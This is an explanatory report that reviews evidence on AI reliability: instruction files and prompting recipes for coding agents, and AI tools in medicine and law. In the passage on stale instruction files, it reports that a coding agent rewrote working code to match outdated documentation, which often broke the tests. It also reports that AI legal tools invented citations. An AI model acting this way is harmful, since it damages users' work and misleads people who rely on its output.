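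Three days later, complaints that OpenAI was secretly sending users' requests to weaker models were still spreading on Chinese forums. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) recommended a web page that claimed to detect this. The page set the model three random challenges, on the theory that each model has recognisable habits when it makes up "random" numbers. If that works, it might show which model answered, but not whether badly configured servers were making the right model perform badly. The forum posts are weak evidence of secret switching, and the faults that OpenAI confirmed could explain at least some of the complaints.

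The complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra in November were different because users knew the version was new. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants, and reports that most feedback was negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

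Complaints about Google's Gemini were widespread, but the evidence was thinner. After users claimed in several Reddit threads that Gemini was getting "dumber", the website Android Authority asked its readers whether they felt it had got worse in recent months. Of the more than 1,200 people who voted, over 60% said yes, just under 20% said no and 14.6% weren't sure (Walker, 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*).

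People who were annoyed with Gemini were probably more likely to vote, and the question may have prompted some of them to think of a decline. Even a representative poll would have the problem that Chen and colleagues identified, because readers who had become used to better models could give the same answers even if Gemini hadn't changed. One reader estimated that its answers had become about five times less thorough and concluded that Google was using less computing power, which only Google could confirm. The reader could test the claim about thoroughness with answers saved from the spring, by running the same prompts again and asking someone else to compare the two sets without seeing the dates.

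## Do popular recipes for reliable output work?

When an assistant gives a bad answer, users often change their instructions instead of switching tools. Colleagues and forum users advise them to promise the model a tip, tell it that it's an expert, ask it to think step by step, or write the project's rules in a file that it reads every time. People can test whether each recipe works by comparing how often a model succeeds on the same tasks with and without it.

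### Instruction files for coding agents

More than 60,000 public software projects now include an instruction file for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. The agent reads it at the start of every session. The file typically describes how the code is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. The makers of agents recommend these files, and several agents can generate one.

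*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether instruction files help. The four agents tested were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with an open model. They attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which come from popular Python projects without instruction files, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent tried every task once without a file and once with an automatically generated one. It also tried the 138 new tasks once with the developers' own file. As in SWE-bench Verified, a task counted as solved if the code passed hidden tests.

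Generated files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the SWE-bench tasks and 2% on the new ones. Developers' files raised it by 2.4%. All three differences could easily be chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% and 23% on the two sets of tasks, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. (An earlier version of the paper concluded that the files tended to reduce success, and McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, still describes it that way.)

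The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when it wasn't mentioned. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost. But overviews of the code, which these files often include, didn't help the agents find the relevant files sooner. A developer who sees an agent follow the file's instructions may conclude that the file works, even if the agent solves no more tasks than before.

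### Why the studies seem to disagree

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) compared agents given no context file, the whole file in the prompt, or a set of reference pages they could look up. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its attempts without a file and 55.6% with either the file or the reference pages. Codex solved 58.8% without a file, 56.9% with the file in its prompt and 52.9% with the reference pages. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true improvement of 30 percentage points.

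In January, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had reported more favorable results in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. With an AGENTS.md file, Codex's median time per task fell from 99 seconds to 70, and its median output was 17% shorter.

| | Lulla and colleagues | Gloaguen and colleagues | Khatri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Codex | Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code | Claude Code, Codex |
| Tasks | 124 small changes | 438 bug fixes and new features | 17 changes |
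| How the agent got the information | File in the project | File in the project | Text in the prompt, or pages to look up |
| Main outcome | Time and amount of text | Passing hidden tests, and cost | Passing hidden tests |
| Result | Faster, with less output | No significant change in success, higher cost | No detectable change in success |

Khatri suggests that the earlier studies may have disagreed because one used Codex and the other Claude, but Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex too. A better explanation is that the studies used different tasks and measured different outcomes. Lulla and colleagues used only code changes of up to 100 lines in up to five files. They checked 50 results to make sure that the agent had made a serious attempt, but they didn't score correctness. An agent can finish sooner without solving more tasks, so their result doesn't conflict with the finding that success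 stayed about the same.

Time and cost may also depend on the file's instructions. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished nearly a quarter sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment. Instructions to test thoroughly could raise the cost.

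Khatri also looked at attempts that had narrowly failed. In one, the agent was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri judged that such mistakes came from poor engineering, and that more information about the project would not have prevented them.

Practitioners have already turned these results into new folk beliefs. A blog post, *i tried to prove agent readiness saves tokens*, says that generated files made agents worse on "five of eight tasks". The eight "tasks" were combinations of an agent and a benchmark, and the average drop was small. The post also says that developers' files helped only when they were short, but Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of length. To the writer's credit, the post includes their own 52-run test, which was inconclusive.

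### Does it matter what the file says?

McMillan tested popular advice about instruction files, including keeping them under about 300 lines. The test file told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote with a particular comment. Over 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, changed the instruction's position, split the file into several, and sometimes added a contradictory instruction elsewhere. None of these changes had a detectable effect on how often Claude Code included the comment. The evidence for no effect is stronger for length and contradictions than for position and splitting.

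In *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, Osmani uses the studies to argue against generated files, then recommends replacing a single file with one for each important directory. McMillan tried a similar arrangement and found no benefit, but the test measured whether agents obeyed a simple instruction about comments, and an agent can do that and still write bad code.

The content of the rules may matter less than people expect. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 58 tasks that it had solved in one or two of three earlier attempts. It solved 50.0% without rules and 63.8% with either carefully chosen rules or rule files picked at random from the internet. All seven sets of rules did better than no rules. Zhang and colleagues conclude that having rules helps, perhaps by making the model more careful, and that their content matters much less.

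Random rules may also have matched expert ones because neither had much effect, and both looked helpful only because the no-rule run was unlucky. The researchers compared all seven sets with the same single run, so one bad run would make every set look good. In their next experiment, they ran the same tasks three times without rules, and the average was 60.3%. Two of the seven sets did better than that average, one tied and four did worse.

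There is much clearer evidence that coding agents usually follow instruction files, even outdated ones. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects whose instruction files were out of date. For example, a file might require `print` for status messages although all the existing code used a logging system. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually still followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

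Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's instructions, telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation and to report any conflicts. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, far too large an effect to be luck, and every run passed its tests. But in every project, the documentation was wrong and the code was right. If a team has just documented a new convention but hasn't yet updated its code, the same sentence could make agents keep using the old convention.

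### Tips, threats, experts and "step by step"

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, the first in a series from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to be polite to a model. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now out of date, 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". Each model answered every question 100 times with each prompt.

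Prompts with "please" and prompts with "I order you" did about equally well overall. The only significant difference was for GPT-4o mini, where the share of questions it got right in a majority of attempts was 6.6 percentage points higher with "please". GPT-4o did 4 points better with "I order you", but that difference could be due to chance.

On single questions, the wording sometimes made a large difference. GPT-4o's success rate was 61 points higher with one wording on one question, and 63 points higher with the other wording on another. With 100 attempts per wording, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 25 points on any of the 198 questions, so the largest gaps were probably real. Two users who each tried one of these questions could honestly give opposite advice about politeness. Neither could apply the finding to a new question, because they would need many attempts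 to learn which wording worked better, and those attempts would already have given them the model's answers.

Telling the model how to format its answer had a more consistent effect. Without that instruction, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 points, and GPT-4o mini's fell by 12.1. The share they got right most of the time barely changed, so the instruction seems to have made the models repeat correct answers more reliably without extending the range of questions they could answer.

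Social media users spread the advice to offer a model a tip. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) took the idea from one such post and tried offers from $1 to $1,000 on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The Wharton group later tested tips and threats and found that they generally made no significant difference to average accuracy. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) does report better performance after threats, but acknowledges that its design can't establish what caused the improvement.

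Expert personas are common in shared instruction files. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one, from a public collection, which begins "You are an expert in TypeScript, React Native, Expo, and Mobile UI development." The Wharton group found that such personas didn't generally make answers more accurate. Their first report had also found that removing a line telling the model it was "a very intelligent assistant" didn't noticeably change average performance. A persona might still change an answer's tone or level of detail, which a multiple-choice test can't measure.

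Asking a model to reason step by step has a better record. It improved answers in many early experiments, though not all. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) found no overall gain on abstract puzzles with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), the request made GPT-4 worse at predicting people's judgements. Many current models reason before answering by default, and the Wharton group found little benefit for these models. The recipe may have stopped helping partly because developers built it into the models.

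Wording can still matter. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) found that trivial changes to a prompt, such as adding encouraging phrases, could alter scores dramatically. But searching systematically for good prompts worked better than adding encouragement, and the prompts found this way carried over better to new questions.

### How useless recipes earn a good reputation

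People usually try a recipe after a bad result. A bad result is often partly bad luck, so the next result will probably be better even if the recipe does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose 1,000 developers each give an agent ten tasks a week, and the agent succeeds on 70% of tasks in the long run. In a given week, about 150 of them will by chance see five successes or fewer, with an average of 4.6. Suppose all 150 then add "You are a world-class engineer" to their instruction file, and the sentence has no effect. The next week they average 7 out of ten, and more than 130 of them (about 88%) do better than the week before. Those developers can truthfully tell their colleagues that their results improved after they added the sentence.

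The other 850 averaged 7.4 and had no reason to try anything. If they had also added the sentence, their average would have fallen to 7, and the sentence would have looked slightly harmful. This kind of evidence against recipes rarely appears because mostly disappointed people try them. If colleagues then adopt a recipe because others did, a few lucky weeks can become a shared belief, as in an information cascade.

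Developers seem to write rules in response to failures. In a survey of 99 developers by Cai and colleagues, 78% said they changed rules to correct the AI's errors, usually by adding a prohibition. Across 160 rule changes examined in the same paper, compliance with the rules rose from 49% before the change to 72% after it. Some of these rules may well have worked. But if developers changed them after an unusually bad spell, compliance would have risen somewhat anyway, and a before-and-after comparison can't show by how much.

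Regression to the mean can also make a harmless rule look harmful. Zhang and colleagues picked 17 tasks that Claude Code had reliably solved, then added one rule at a time. Claude Code failed at least two of the tasks under 14 of the 18 rules. It also failed two when the researchers reran the tasks without any rule.

Separating a rule's effect from luck requires repeating the same task with and without the rule. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, did this for five past failures of AI agents in a personal collection of files and scripts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks, with up to three runs in each condition. In three of the four, the original failure didn't occur with or without the fix, so anyone who tested only with the fix would have wrongly credited it. In the fourth, the fix was an automatic check that blocked the agent's changes until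 the numbers in the documentation were right. The agent left outdated numbers there in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two completed runs with it.

Some fixes may have been useful for an older model. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had banned em dashes from cover letters and added a check to enforce the ban. Two older Claude models still used an em dash in 2 of 12 drafts, while Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used none in 12. These samples are too small to show that the newer models have stopped using em dashes, but the results suggest why a rule may need retesting after an upgrade.

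Few people run such comparisons, and those who do often repeat them too few times. In an experiment published by the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the AGENTS.md format, the experimenter first ran a task once with an instruction file and once without. The run with the file was 44% slower and 41% more expensive. After five runs of each, the experimenter decided that the conclusion from the first pair was wrong. Repeating a task needn't cost much, though. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 main test runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

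Testing one new instruction is much easier than finding out which old ones are safe to delete. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied 1,867 projects and found that the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, with the median file ending up with 39. Two instructions may do the same job, so that removing either one is harmless but removing both causes a failure. To rule out every such case for the median file, a team would have to test all 2³⁹ combinations, or about 550 billion. A note explaining why somebody added an instruction would make it much easier to decide whether to delete it, but only 0.9% of instructions included one.

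### Goals that the tests didn't score

A recipe can be worth keeping even if it doesn't raise the success rate on a benchmark. Many teams write instruction files to make agents use the right tools, follow the house style or leave certain files alone. The automated tests in these studies mostly check whether the code works, not whether the agent met these requirements. Gloaguen and colleagues showed that agents follow such instructions, and they recommend using the files for requirements that agents couldn't learn from the project's existing documentation. They didn't measure whether the files made code more secure or more efficient.

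Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, compared code quality in open-source projects before and after they adopted coding agents. Among projects that hadn't used AI coding tools before, a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 53% in those without instruction files or similar configuration and by 27% in those with them. The researchers didn't assign the files at random, and teams that write them may also review code more carefully, so the files may not have caused the difference.

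This defence works best when a team says what its recipe is meant to achieve. If a file exists to enforce house style, the team can remove it for a random half of its next 40 tasks and count the style corrections made by reviewers who don't know which tasks had the file.

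## How have mistaken beliefs about reliability affected medicine and law?

A programming team that misjudges an instruction file mostly wastes time and money. Doctors and lawyers do safety-relevant work, in which an undetected error can seriously harm people, rights or critical systems, so their mistaken beliefs may hurt patients and clients. Both professions have relied too much on AI tools and have also rejected correct advice from them. The effects on patients and clients are much harder to show, because most studies measure only accuracy or opinions.

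### A sepsis alarm that spread before outsiders tested it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic record software many US hospitals use, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which was a statistical formula rather than a language model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) states that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

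Epic had tested the model at three sites and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined independent tests covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results differed so much between hospitals that no average describes the model well.

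University of Michigan researchers published the best-known of these tests in 2021. At the standard alert setting, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, according to a summary in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Hospitals can choose the score that triggers an alert, and a lower one would have caught more cases but also produced more false alarms. However, the AUROC already takes every possible setting into account.

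Wong and colleagues suggest that the model performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so an alert that follows the order can count as a correct prediction without giving the doctor any new information.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong and colleagues compared both versions at four health systems, using 227,091 hospital visits between 2023 and 2025. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its correct warnings typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors ordered any test or drug that suggested they suspected sepsis.

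Most of the model's alerts were still false. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Out of 1,000 patients at Michigan, about 41 would develop sepsis, and the model would flag 25 of them. It would also flag about 163 of the other 959, so only 25 of the 188 flagged patients (13%) would have sepsis. At the best site, 26% would. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a useful warning in only about 42% of all cases there.

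The same sepsis model can look excellent or poor depending on what researchers count as one prediction. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, but if a whole hospital stay is treated as one prediction, a single high score at any time before sepsis begins counts as a success. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version by this method, but 0.62 when each score was evaluated separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. A manager who has read the first figure and a nurse who answers the alerts could disagree about the model without either being wrong.

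By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's model, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Dismissing the current model because of the 2021 results means relying on outdated evidence, but those results still matter to a hospital that never upgraded.

None of these tests shows that patients died because hospitals trusted the first version. The tests measured the model's predictions, and a doctor may notice sepsis that the model misses. They also don't show why hospitals adopted it. Hospital leaders may have believed Epic's figures, followed other hospitals, or switched on what came with their software. Hospitals adopted the model before it was independently tested, but we can only infer that a mistaken belief led them to do so.

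### Rejecting advice that was right

Whether a hospital's tool helps also depends on what clinicians do with its advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, published in October 2026, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's recommendation in 499 of 1,300 assessments.

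| Response to the disagreement | Assessments | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's recommendation | 395 | 95.9% |
| Rejected it | 104 | 31.7% |

Clinicians who rejected the advice were therefore usually wrong. But they weren't rejecting it at random. The AI was wrong in at least 32% of the cases where they rejected its advice, and in only 4% of those where they accepted it. They had some ability to spot bad advice, and used it too freely. (In the 71 rejections that ended in a wrong diagnosis, the AI may have been right, or it may have made a different mistake.)

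Otology professors rejected the AI's advice 34% of the time when they disagreed with it, compared with 20% for junior residents. The professors' rejections were also more often right (42%, compared with about 17% for the junior residents). Overall, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's advice and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI's diagnosis had matched the clinician's original, correct one, so its advice can't easily explain the change.

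*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) found a similar result in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners made more correct decisions with AI, but disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were more reluctant to follow the AI's advice. The paper suggests that they may have preferred their own expertise, which is plausible, but they could also have had a sensible habit of not changing a diagnosis without a strong reason.

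*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial, published in 2024, in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected good answers, but others may not have known how to ask for them. That model is long out of date, and a score on written cases doesn't show how it would have done with patients.

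### Accepting advice that was wrong

Some experiments on wrong advice have found much larger effects. The clearest estimate, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, comes from an older study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them and made 12 of the last 40 wrong.

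| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had a reason to trust the product, because the researchers had made its first ten suggestions correct. A real tool that was wrong 30% of the time, as this one was afterwards, would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. The experiment shows how strongly a good start can affect experts, but not how often a real product misleads them.

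A simulation published in October 2026, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested radiology residents on breast imaging. They chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of assessments when the AI's risk estimate was correct and 67.3% when the researchers had deliberately made it wrong. The drop was concentrated among residents early in their training. The comparison doesn't show how the residents would have done without AI, so we can't tell whether using it would help them overall.

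Asking clinicians whether they trust a tool may not reveal how often they accept its mistakes. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied fairly little on AI. The dermatologists were specialists judging images, while the nurses read short descriptions of general cases, which may be harder to check. Clinicians probably have no single tendency to trust AI too much or too little.

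Physicians may also keep following a wrong system after seeing evidence against it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI labelled fictitious patients as either very sensitive or barely sensitive to a treatment, although all of them were equally sensitive. The physicians treated one patient after another and saw the results, which should have been enough to reveal that the labels were useless, but they struggled to learn this. Participants in the belief-updating experiments described earlier also often left their estimates unchanged after seeing a result.

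All of these experiments used images, written cases or invented patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have not involved a live consultation, even a simulated one. One exception is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients. Its researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help, and did barely better than guessing at telling them apart. They also found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

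This is good evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. It doesn't rule out a doctor following one piece of bad advice, because a few such cases would hardly change the pattern of the notes.

### What doctors think of colleagues who use AI

A doctor's decision to use AI may depend on colleagues' opinions as well as on the tool. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* describes an experiment in which 276 clinicians each read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of a physician and rated the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 when the physician didn't use generative AI, 4.99 when the physician used it to check a decision, and 3.79 when the physician used it as the main tool for making the decision.

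The same clinicians acknowledged that AI could improve accuracy, and they viewed it more favourably when an institution had customised it. They may therefore have given low ratings because they believed a skilled physician shouldn't need the tool, rather than because they thought it was unreliable.

Patients may react similarly, though the effect looks smaller. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 US adults rated a physician's competence at 3.85 on average with no mention of AI, and at 3.66 when the physician used it for diagnosis. Even using AI for administrative work lowered the rating to 3.71, which fear of a wrong diagnosis can't explain. People were also less willing to make an appointment with a physician who used AI for any purpose.

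Doctors who expect such reactions have a reason to avoid AI or to hide that they use it, as the office workers described earlier did. But both experiments measured ratings of imaginary physicians. Neither tested whether real doctors use AI less because of what colleagues or patients might think, so the effect on adoption is an inference.

### Utah's counted record

Utah has tried to make trust in a medical AI depend on a record of its work. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised it to test AI-written prescriptions, ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports. The AI can prescribe treatments for acne to new patients, and physicians check its work in three stages, which Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes:

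1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

Utah's agreement with the company (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) lasts 12 months. Under the agreement, the state doesn't endorse the technology, and the company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. State-vetted outside auditors are to check the results statistically. Epic's sepsis model, by contrast, was in hundreds of hospitals before independent researchers published tests of it.

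If the physician finds nothing wrong with the first 100 patients' prescriptions, the true error rate could still be almost 3%, by the rule of three described earlier in this report. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be about 0.6%, or one patient in 167. That may be good enough for acne creams, but a drug that could kill someone would need a much longer error-free record.

The weekly samples will reveal common errors much sooner than rare ones. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the AI makes a mistake in 1% of prescriptions. The chance that the sample includes at least one mistake is 18% in any week and 55% over four weeks. A physician who reads the AI's recommendation before forming an opinion may also miss mistakes, like the radiologists who saw wrong suggestions. Some harms, such as a bad reaction to a treatment, may appear only after the review.

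Even so, the physician and the state can check whether this kind of trust is justified. If the AI does badly with the first 100 patients, the physician can correct its prescriptions before anyone uses them, and the state can calculate an error rate instead of relying on anecdotes.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

In a widely publicized 2023 case, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. People call such false or invented output a hallucination. Companies that sell legal research tools soon promised to solve the problem with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and gives the documents it finds to a language model to write an answer.

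LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, wrote that its tool "does not make up facts". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2024 test of such claims with more than 200 legal questions. The researchers published their plan before running the test and graded the answers by hand.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
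|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but only because Ask Practical Law AI so often failed to give a proper answer. When it did answer, it was wrong nearly half the time. All three tools tested hallucinated less often overall than GPT-4.

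The vendors and the researchers defined hallucination differently. LexisNexis promised only that its *linked citations* were free of hallucinations, which could simply mean that each linked case existed. Magesh and colleagues also counted any false statement and any claim that a source supported something it didn't. When they asked Lexis+ AI about opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it named a real case that another judge had decided, so the answer was false even though the citation was genuine. A lawyer who took "hallucination-free" to mean "correct" would have expected far more than LexisNexis had strictly promised.

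Some of the test's questions contained deliberate mistakes or covered areas where the researchers expected trouble, so 17% isn't the failure rate for everyday legal research. Westlaw's answers were also much longer than the others, with more statements that could be wrong. According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), Thomson Reuters responded that its internal tests had found fewer hallucinations. But the vendors didn't publish the data outsiders would have needed to check.

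The tools have also changed. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the Stanford test "old and outdated" and criticises people who still use it against vendors. It also found that most of the vendors had quietly dropped or softened their earlier promises. LexisNexis replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title of a blog post, and others began telling customers to "trust but verify". Harvey, an early competitor, seems never to have promised perfection.

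AI did better in a newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 US legal research questions without knowing who or what had written them. Three legal AI products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78%, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. The AI products did better than the lawyers on three quarters of the questions, but most had trouble when a question involved the laws of several states.

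This comparison with lawyers is useful because a tool that makes mistakes may still make fewer than the person it helps. But Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and some that had signed up for legal research chose not to take part. Vendors that expect a bad result have the most reason to leave, so the published scores may overstate how well the industry's tools perform. The test didn't include LexisNexis or Westlaw, and its scores can't be compared directly with the Stanford ones because the questions and grading were different.

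Few other tests could settle the matter. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a research review, finds that studies appear slowly and measure different tasks, while the tools change quickly. Using AI to check citations doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5, now out of date, found 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct.

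### Why 2,334 cases are not an error rate

The most widely quoted evidence about AI in law is a count of court decisions that mention invented citations or other hallucinated material, kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher and lecturer in Paris. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and, by then, 117 in the fourth.

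Reports that cases are growing and reports that they are falling can both be right, because yearly and quarterly counts can move in opposite directions and a running total can't fall. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier total of 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026. That year therefore already had more cases than all previous years combined, even though each quarter had fewer than the last.

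None of these numbers shows how often AI invents a citation. The number of recorded cases depends on at least three things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share that reaches the database

Very different situations could produce the same count, as these invented figures show.

| AI-assisted filings | Share with invented material | Share recorded | Recorded cases |
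|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 40% | 400 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 40% | 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 4% | 400 |

An invented case enters Charlotin's database only if somebody notices it, a judge mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often spot invented cases and judges sometimes do. If neither checks, the database omits the case. Charlotin also covers the United States better than other countries because U.S. court records are easier to search.

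Even a complete count of invented cases in court filings would depend on how carefully lawyers check their drafts, as well as on how often models make errors. If a lawyer finds five invented cases in a draft and deletes them before filing, the court never learns of the model's failure.

The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* gives a rough estimate of AI use in complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit. Researchers ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 random complaints from US federal courts, and it flagged 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18.0% of those from early 2026. If other filings followed the same trend and judges kept reporting invented citations as often as before, the rate of invented citations per AI-assisted filing probably fell in 2026. But the detector finds AI-written text, not research done with AI, and complaints generally cite fewer cases than briefs do.

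Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. But *Commit or Abstain?* cites research which found that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Products that search a database could have improved even if the models inside them had not. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or judges may have stopped writing about invented citations because they are no longer surprised by them.

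Errors may also have become harder to recognise. In April 2026 a federal appeals court criticised a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI tool. The brief cited real cases, but some of its quotations were false and some of its arguments were misleading. Checking that each case existed would not have caught these errors.

The cases are also weaker evidence about lawyers than the headlines suggest. Most involve people who represent themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). A British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 entries in October 2026. Its compiler provisionally attributed 64% of them to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, but warns that some entries are only suspected cases and that the figures can't show which group makes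 more errors.

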